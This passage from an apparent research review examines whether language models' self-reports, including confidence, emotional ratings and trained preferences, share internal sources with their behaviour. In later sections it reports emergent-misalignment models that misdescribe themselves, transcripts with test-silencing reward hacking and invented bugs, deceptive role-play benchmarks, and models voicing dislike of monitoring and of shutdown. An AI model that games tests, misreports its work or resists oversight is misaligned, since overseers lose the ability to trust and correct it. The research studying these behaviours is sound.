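A threshold alone could produce that difference. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below 70%, its confidence predicts its decision perfectly, even if it poorly predicts whether the answer is correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the probability of the chosen answer could predict. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (a median score of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

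Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. It could also reflect a sincere but mistaken estimate of correctness. A model that has learned a common misconception might give it a high confidence rating and choose to show it to the user. In either case, one internal quantity could produce both the rating and the decision.

In Gemma 4 31B, activations just after the answer, before the model had read anything about abstaining, predicted with a score of 0.94 whether it would later abstain. They predicted whether the answer was correct with a score of only 0.66. Kumaran then built one direction from high and low stated confidence and another from high and low answer probability, and removed the overlap between them. Using what remained of the stated-confidence direction to steer the model towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Steering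 towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already abstained on only about 15% of questions.

This is the best evidence so far that stated confidence and abstention have a common source, since a direction derived from one changed the other. But the model later keeps most of the answers to which it gives high stated confidence, so the direction may contain a separate tendency to keep an answer. Removing the overlap with answer probability would not remove that tendency. Kumaran also added the direction at the last token of the abstention prompt, where it could have acted on the decision without changing any earlier estimate. The study reports how this steering affected abstention but not whether it changed stated confidence.

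### The same token in error detection

The signal after an answer also contributes to error detection. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B labelled its earlier answer correct or incorrect and then answered again. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had labelled incorrect and 27% of the wrong answers it had labelled correct.

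The researchers used *d*′, a statistic that is 0 at chance, to measure how well these judgements separated right answers from wrong ones. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced *d*′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line break at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Ablating the line break alone had no effect, although the same kind of ablation had partly disrupted the ratings in the study of verbal confidence.

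These results are more likely to arise because the last token of the answer carries the same signal as the line break than because stated confidence and error detection are separate. At layer 27, ablating that token alone left *d*′ at 0.82, and ablating the line break as well reduced it to 0.31. An experiment that blocked only the line break could therefore leave behaviour intact because the model had another copy of the estimate. The two studies also used different prompts and measures of damage.

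### Ratings that follow the question

Ratings of emotional states appear to arise differently. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each in 100 ten-turn conversations. They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity by comparing activations under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad. After every reply, they asked the model to rate its current state from 0 to 9. They left the question and rating out of the continuing conversation so that earlier ratings could not affect later ones.

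The table shows how strongly ratings varied with the probe for the same state. A value of 0.1 means the rating rises by a tenth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation on the probe. Each range covers the averages for the four states.

| Position of the probe reading | Association with the rating |
|---|---|
| Over the reply, before the rating question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Start of the answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
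| Start of the next reply, after an ordinary message | −0.02 to 0.04 |

The rating question shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much. Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose, while the corresponding probe readings taken before the question fell.

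Steering along the probes changed the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. It also made the models' replies express the chosen state more strongly, according to a language-model judge. The same directions can therefore affect both a rating and the tone of ordinary text, though neither result shows which signals the unsteered model uses. The rating varied more with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and a model's rating of itself was nearly as closely related to its rating of the user as to its rating of "the assistant". Ratings were no more specific to the probed state in larger models.

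Martorell and Bianchi conclude that researchers should not use such ratings to measure the state a model was in before it was asked, unless they have shown that the ratings track that state. A developer who asks a model about its wellbeing may mostly be measuring how the model responds to being asked.

The contrast with confidence is less certain than it appears. After the question, the probe reads the same activations that produce the rating, so it may partly detect the rating itself. Before the question, the main measurement averages over the whole reply, which could miss an emotion signal concentrated at a single token, as the confidence signal was just after the answer. Patching the activations at that token would test whether an earlier emotional state affects the rating.

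### Monitoring the state or reading the text

A model might also estimate its confidence from clues in the text, such as how obscure a question is, without monitoring its own processing. In 2025, Ji-An and colleagues claimed that models can monitor their activations, because models could learn from a few examples to predict labels derived from those activations. They also asked models to shift their activations towards a chosen label, and treated this as a form of control.

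In their May 2026 reanalysis, Singh and colleagues found that they could predict such labels from the input alone. The same was largely true of labels from another experiment, which recorded whether a model relied on its stored knowledge or on a conflicting statement in the prompt. The models scored closer to chance on new labels that could not be predicted from the sentences' meaning. This undermines the original evidence for monitoring, although the new labels may also have been harder to learn from a few examples.

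The confidence studies only partly address this objection. In the abstention study, stated confidence still predicted abstention after the researchers controlled for question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text and the content of the question. But their measure of content kept only 23% of the variation in a standard numerical summary of each question and left out the model's answer. A stronger test would compare the model's confidence with another model's estimate from the same question and answer.

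### An experiment that measures both outputs

None of these studies reports stated confidence and abstention under the same intervention. An experiment on Gemma 3 27B could measure both.

1. Start two runs with the same question, answer and line break. End one with a request for a rating from 0 to 9 and the other with a choice between giving the answer and abstaining.
2. Find a direction that separates high from low stated confidence. At the line break and the last token of the answer, replace the activation's value along this direction with its value from a question with much higher or lower confidence.
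3. Find the attention heads that carry this change into the rating. Stop them from reading either position, and block the same heads in the abstention run.
4. Before the model writes anything, record the average rating implied by the probabilities of the ten digits, and the log-odds of abstaining.
5. Repeat the experiment with a direction that separates answers the model keeps from answers it withholds.

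| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Both directions change both outputs, and the block stops both changes | A shared generator whose signal reaches both outputs through some of the same heads |
| Both directions change both outputs, but the block stops only the change in ratings | A shared generator with separate readouts |
| Each direction changes only the output used to find it | Separate representations, or directions that affect only one readout |

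In comparison runs, the researchers should swap values between questions with similar confidence and make changes of equal impact along random directions. To check for general damage, they should ask the model to rate the answer's length and make a simple choice about the question's subject, using the same formats as the main tasks.

If the model's abstention changes but its confidence rating doesn't, the cause could still be a different threshold for showing an answer rather than a change in confidence. The researchers could check by adding a third run in which the model can ask for help. Lower confidence should make it ask more often, but a higher threshold for showing an answer would not necessarily do so.

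## Testing for a shared generator

Atkinson and colleagues tested whether a model's choices and its descriptions of them have the same source. They first trained preferences into the model, so they knew what an accurate description would be. They could then compare the parts of the network that produced the choices with the parts that produced the descriptions.

### Hidden preferences for invented characters

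They took the task from *Self-Interpretability* by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025). A model learns to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom is shopping for one kind of thing. Gregor Samsa, for example, chooses between washing machines. The machines differ in five attributes, such as noise and price, and Samsa has a hidden weight for each. Atkinson and colleagues drew the weights at random and rescaled them so that the largest was 100 or −100. The value of an item *x* is

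U(*x*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the weight of attribute *i*, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range. Suppose there were only two attributes, and Samsa's weights were −100 for noise and 40 for price. A machine 20% of the way up the noise range and 30% of the way up the price range is worth −20 + 12 = −8. A machine at 50% and 90% is worth −50 + 36 = −14, so Samsa takes the quieter one.

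The training examples show only which item the character, Samsa, picks. Afterwards, in a separate context, the researchers ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute, from −100 to 100. The model cannot guess these weights from common sense, because Samsa is as likely to want a loud machine as a quiet one.

A model may use weights that differ from the hidden ones, so Atkinson and colleagues estimated the weights it used by fitting a logistic regression to its choices. They define faithfulness as the correlation between the estimated weights and the reported ones.

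The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers, using low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a parameter matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes (W + BA)*x*, and training changes only A and B. At an early checkpoint, the weights behind the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. At a later checkpoint, the two correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report. A model can therefore learn to choose according to the hidden weights before it can accurately report the weights behind its choices.

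Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned the choices well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with those choices, and the researchers can't explain why. When the 32B checkpoints were allowed to reason in writing before reporting, their reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training. Written reasoning may give the model another way to find the answer, such as imagining a few purchases and inferring the weights from them.

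### Moving the preferences to earlier layers

To locate the preferences in each checkpoint, Atkinson and colleagues switched off the adapters in all layers before a given point, or in all layers after it, and moved that point through the network. The choices and the reports changed five or six layers earlier in the later checkpoint than in the early one. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference only if the preference appears early enough in the network for the model's existing machinery for verbal description to use it. On this account, the preferences in the early checkpoint appear in time to affect the choice but too late to affect the description.

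The two checkpoints also differ in how long they had trained, so this comparison can't show that location matters. Another experiment changed the location directly. Qwen3-14B never learned to report accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 and froze the rest, its reports became markedly more accurate. Training only later layers left faithfulness at about zero or below, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer parameters.

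The freezing experiment is good evidence that where a model stores its preferences affects how accurately it reports them. It also shows that the link between choice and report depends on how the model learned the choice, since the same model trained on the same data can end up with or without that link. It doesn't show that one stored preference produces both the choice and the report, because the early layers could hold two copies.

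The results carried over only partly to Google's Gemma 4. Of 15 training configurations, the only ones that produced both good choices and accurate reports used the 31-billion-parameter model. Reports either improved along with choices or stayed poor, so there was no late jump. But the accurate reporter the researchers examined did store its preferences in earlier layers than the inaccurate one.

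### Attribution patching

If choices and reports use the same stored preferences, the same components should matter for both. Ordinary patching would test this with a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components at once by multiplying the change in each component by the corresponding gradient, which approximates the effect when the change is small.

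Atkinson and colleagues applied it to small adapters that each held one new character's preferences. They built the adapters in pairs from the same data and starting values, adding one to the early checkpoint and the other to the late one. They kept 32 pairs in which both models made good choices and wrote valid reports, but only the model based on the late checkpoint reported accurately. They then scored each adapter as follows.

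1. Run the model on a prompt that asks for a choice, with the adapter at full strength, and record the probabilities it gives to the possible answers.
2. Repeat the run with the adapter's output multiplied by a strength β, using seven values between 0 and 1.
3. At each strength, measure the loss L, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full-strength probabilities and the new ones. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.
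4. Compute a score for every number that each component of the adapter outputs.
5. Do the same with prompts that ask for a report, measuring the loss at the digits of the reported weights.

If a component would add the vector δₜ at token *t* before scaling, its scores are

*a* = Σₜ meanᵦ[δₜ ⊙ ∂L/∂(βδₜ)]

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Averaging over several strengths matters because the network is nonlinear. With three steps or fewer, the method found much less difference between accurate and inaccurate reporters than it did with four or more.

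Attribution similarity is the cosine between the full list of scores for choices, *a*_D, and the full list for reports, *a*_R:

similarity = (*a*_D · *a*_R)/(‖*a*_D‖ ‖*a*_R‖)

Suppose the three parts of an adapter had scores of (3, 1, 0) for choices and (0, 1, 3) for reports. The cosine similarity would be 1/10, because the two tasks depend mostly on different parts. If the scores for reports were (6, 2, 0), the similarity would be 1, because it is not affected by the overall size of the scores.

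The average similarity was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that did not, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36). Ten pairs chosen at random, without the selection rules, gave a difference of 0.21. Reports depended most on components at layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

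### Using one task's components for the other

Attribution scores are only estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues followed them with an intervention. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their scores on one task, switched on only the top *k*, and ran the other task. They then measured how much of the adapter's effect these few matrices recovered:

recovered = 1 − KL(full, top *k*)/KL(full, none)

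If the divergence is 2 with no matrices on and 0.5 with ten on, the ten recover 75% of the effect. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the inaccurate ones to recover the same fraction.

This makes it unlikely that an accurate reporter keeps its choices and reports in entirely separate matrices. But randomly chosen matrices also recovered more in the accurate reporters. The researchers take that as a further sign of sharing, though these adapters might just be easier to approximate with a few of their parts. Ranking the matrices on the same task they are tested on would show how much of the advantage is unrelated to sharing.

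Switching on a whole matrix, like clamping a whole vector, can affect both outputs even when they use different parts of it. Each matrix in these adapters has rank 2, so one direction could carry Samsa's dislike of noise into his choices while another carries it into the reports.

The comparison between groups also has a weakness, because every accurate reporter was built on the late checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the early checkpoint. The 32 pairs show that the difference holds for many characters, but not that it would hold for other training runs. Atkinson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the 100 characters within the early checkpoint, which described some of them much better than others. Characters with higher attribution similarity tended to have more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.197 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.375), which corresponds to about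 4% of the variance.

Scores also varied widely among the accurate reporters, with a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.26. The researchers therefore claim to distinguish groups of models, not individual ones, and they don't treat a low score as strong evidence that a report is false. They suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't depend on the preferences they describe.

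That possibility exposes a gap in the test, which compares accurate reports with inaccurate ones. An inaccurate report contains little information about the preferences, so it is likely to share few components with the choices. A test of grounding should compare accurate reports that depend on the preferences with accurate reports that bypass them. Researchers could produce the second kind by training a model on written statements of each character's weights and, separately, on the character's choices. If attribution similarity is a sign of grounding, it should be lower in those models even though their reports are accurate.

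The setting is also narrow. The preferences are linear, have five parts and belong to small adapters, whereas a disposition such as caution may be spread through the whole model. The reports also describe a character, Gregor Samsa. Although the prompts contain questions about how heavily "you" weighed each attribute, the model's answers could come from what it has learned about him, as they might for any character in a novel.

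### Training choices and testing reports

Attribution patching requires access to a model's weights. With closed models, researchers can instead train one output and see whether the other changes. If both outputs have the same source, training that alters it should change both.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on unlabelled choices that consistently favoured either the risky option or the safe one. When asked afterwards, the models described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, in line with their training. They can't have copied these self-descriptions from the training examples, which contained none. But as Plunkett and colleagues point out, the self-descriptions and the models' choices may still be separate effects of the same training.

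Plunkett and colleagues made the reports harder to guess by using the hidden-preference task. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each of 100 characters and asked the models, in separate contexts, for the weights that guided those choices. They then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences they had not trained, so the models relied on their own ideas of what a character such as Jean Valjean would look for in a breakfast cereal. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the weights that guided the choices.

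| Characters tested and training received | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained characters: no training (original model's reports) | .10 | −.01 |
| Trained characters: training on choices | .54 | .50 |
| Trained characters: training on choices and on reports for other characters | .74 | .75 |
| New characters: training on choices | .46 | .40 |
| New characters: training on choices and on reports for trained characters | .71 | .70 |

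The second row rules out an informed guess based on what people usually prefer, since the original models would have guessed equally well. The last row rules out the possibility that training on reports merely taught the models particular weights, but it doesn't rule out common sense, which can shape both the choices and the reports for new characters. The models may have learned how to express sensible guesses on the required scale. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect. They note that training on choices may have incidentally taught the models to report accurately without "looking inward".

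One way to test whether a model's self-report is an informed guess is to ask it about models in general instead of about itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how they would behave in nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to pushback or misusing a tool. When the models saw the exact test items, their predictions correlated at only 0.24 with their behaviour. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The native preferences of GPT-4o need the same comparison, with another model predicting its weights.

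### One vector behind both outputs

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, investigated why training a model on choices can change its self-descriptions. They used an adapter at a single layer to fine-tune Gemma 3 12B to make either risky or safe choices, and recorded what the adapter added to the activations. It added nearly the same direction whether the model was reading a training example or a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, so fine-tuning had in effect given the model a permanent steering vector. They also trained a steering vector from scratch on the choices alone, and it changed the model's self-descriptions as effectively as a full adapter did.

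This is the most direct evidence that one internal change can drive both outputs. The training rewarded only choices, so nothing in it favoured adding a separate component for self-description. Wang and colleagues propose that the model already had a general representation of risk, used in many tasks, and that training pushed the activations towards it.

This seems to contradict the steering experiments of Kocielnik and colleagues, in which directions derived from a model's own choices changed its gambling but not its questionnaire answers. Those directions came from contrasting favourable and unfavourable rounds of one game, while the training choices used by Wang and colleagues covered many situations that had little in common except risk. The results may differ because training on varied choices finds a general concept, while a single game yields something specific to that game. The models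 and the questions about risk also differed, so settling this would require an experiment that used both kinds of data on one model.

The vector may also change the self-description directly, by promoting words such as "cautious", which would be a case of causal bypassing. When Wang and colleagues applied the unembedding to the vector for safe behaviour, the ten highest-scoring words included "cautious", "cautions" and "lowering". Researchers could test for bypassing by removing the part of the vector that promotes such words and checking whether the self-description still changes.

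Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found similar vectors for three kinds of training: making risky choices, writing insecure code, and manipulating a user into saying a chosen word. A rank-1 adapter at one layer, the smallest possible, was enough to produce accurate self-descriptions in every response about risk and in 85% of those about code. On the word game, it scored 66% and 56% for two target words.

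The vectors for risk and for code were nearly at right angles, and swapping them between domains produced accurate self-descriptions in only 10–22% of responses. Bozoukov and colleagues infer that the models learn a separate self-description in each domain and have no general faculty of self-awareness. The failed swaps are stronger evidence for this than the angles, because Wang and colleagues found that retraining a vector for the same task with a new random seed could also produce a quite different direction. The scores measure only the accuracy of self-descriptions, not how far each vector also reproduced the trained behaviour.

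### A change of persona

Training on one kind of behaviour may also change the character that a model plays. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, becomes harmful on unrelated topics. According to *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), such models also rate themselves as more harmful than they did before fine-tuning, and the ratings fall after further training reverses the misalignment.

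These ratings could be accurate without any self-inspection. If fine-tuning makes the model play a malicious character, the model can answer questions about itself as that character would. The character then causes both the harmful behaviour and the self-description, and the model need not read any internal record of the behaviour.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of bad data. They asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one fitted it better. They also measured harmful behaviour as the share of 350 questions on which at least one of ten answers was harmful.

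| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Gave a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

A single malicious character that always describes itself truthfully can't explain the last three rows. When the researchers showed the insecure-code model one of its own answers beside a substitute, it recognised its harmless answers 97% of the time and its harmful ones 14%. Perhaps fine-tuning changed the traits that produce harmful answers but not those that produce self-descriptions, or perhaps the models play a character who lies about itself.

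Weckauff and colleagues favour the view that harmful behaviour and self-assessment are separate traits. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for the two were nearly at right angles. But this was true of every model, including those whose self-descriptions matched their behaviour, so it can't explain why the other models' self-descriptions didn't match.

A change of persona is a much weaker explanation for the hidden-preference results. No stereotype of Gregor Samsa includes exact weights for the noise and price of a washing machine, so a model that reports them must have learned them from training on his choices.

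### Training reflections and testing honesty

In the opposite test, researchers train what a model says about itself and measure what it does. Counterfactual reflection training, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in their work on J-space, is the most detailed example. They reasoned that if a model thinks with concepts it is disposed to put into words, changing what it would say when asked to reflect should change how it acts when nobody asks.

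The researchers took ten thousand tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, let Claude Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and cut off the transcript at a random turn. Some transcripts contained misconduct, such as making a function always return "false" to silence a failing test. The researchers then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce an answer, they gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave, and asked it to reflect on the task in its own words. They then fine-tuned the model to produce the reflection from the transcript and question, without the principles.

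The researchers tested the model on two benchmarks without asking it to reflect. The first used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and then invented one by editing the code. The model had to write a progress summary. The second used 100 role-plays in which a system prompt gave the model a job with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as exaggerating a legal risk to earn higher fees. Another model graded the answers from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (fully dishonest).

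Gurnee and colleagues then identified the words about ethics and reflection that had become more active in J-space after training, and ablated those words' lens vectors. For comparison, they did the same in the original model.

| Model | Invented bug | Deceptive role |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original, ethical words ablated | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained on reflections | 0.07 | 0.05 |
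| Trained on reflections, ethical words ablated | 0.22 | 0.23 |

With the invented bugs, the ablation nearly eliminated the benefit of training but had no effect on the original model, so general damage can't explain the loss. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the ethical concepts that training had added to J-space. The result for deceptive roles is weaker, because the ablation made both models less honest. The gap between them fell from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of the benefit survived.

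Since the model wrote no reflection during the tests, the improvement can't have come from reading its own resolutions. But the reflections used in training are mostly statements of principle rather than descriptions of an internal state. Honest progress summaries are also close to reports, because the model is describing what it has done. The experiment shows that training on one kind of honest statement improves others. Showing an effect on action would require a task with a non-verbal outcome, such as whether the agent edits the code at all.

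Training on principled reflections could also produce the same results by making the model more principled in general. Comparing this model with one trained on third-person essays about the same principles would show whether it matters that the model talks about itself. Even if it does, the training may have created the link between reflection and conduct. The result would then be evidence that training can create such a link, not that reports and behaviour already shared a generator in the original model.

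Other studies of trained self-descriptions have the same difficulty. *Consciousness Cluster* reports that models trained to claim they are conscious also express new preferences. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), these include a dislike of having their reasoning monitored and sadness about being shut down, neither of which appears in the training data. But telling GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning to act as if it were conscious shifted its preferences in generally the same directions, and by more than fine-tuning did. This suggests that the training evokes a familiar character rather than uncovering preferences the model already had.

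Training can also change the behaviour that a report is supposed to describe. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned a model on its own behavioural record and found that it learned to make some narrow predictions about itself, but its behaviour also changed. Researchers who train a model to report accurately therefore need to measure its behaviour again after training.

### Building the link by design

Some researchers have deliberately tried to create a causal link between report and behaviour. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) studied agents exploring a simulated house with a duck in each of four outer rooms. Each duck had a made-up name, such as "dax", and the agent earned a reward for finding the one it was told to collect. To do well, it had to remember which duck was where. A small network called a decoder turned the agent's memory into a message that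 named the duck's room.

Roy and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A message is correlationally faithful if the agent acts consistently with it, for example by going to the room it names. It is causally faithful if changing the message to name another room makes the agent go there. An ordinary decoder can't be causally faithful, because nothing in the agent depends on its output.

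Feeding the message back into the agent barely helped. The agent's memory already contained everything in the message, so training gave it no reason to use the message. Causal self-talk removes this redundancy by replacing the agent's current memory *m*ₜ with an earlier one while keeping the current message *z*ₜ and the next observation *x*ₜ₊₁. The experiments always went back to the memory from the start of the episode, *m*₀:

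*m*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ₊₁, *z*ₜ, *m*₀)

An agent in this position knows where the duck is only if it uses the message. The researchers tried rewarding it for finding the duck, training it to reconstruct the memory it had lost, and training it to act as it would have with that memory. When messages were simple codes for rooms, all three methods made the agent follow altered messages much more often. When messages were sentences, rewarding the agent worked best, and training it to reconstruct the memory did not work.

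Roy and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of the test. An altered message was effective only when they also erased the agent's memory. An agent that follows a message when it has nothing else to go on might still ignore it when its memory is intact.

Causal self-talk differs from a shared generator because the memory causes the message, which then causes the behaviour, as when a language model acts on a sentence it has just written. Researchers can therefore test a report by changing it and watching what the agent does. This link also makes the report part of the mechanism it describes, so an error in the report can cause an error in behaviour.
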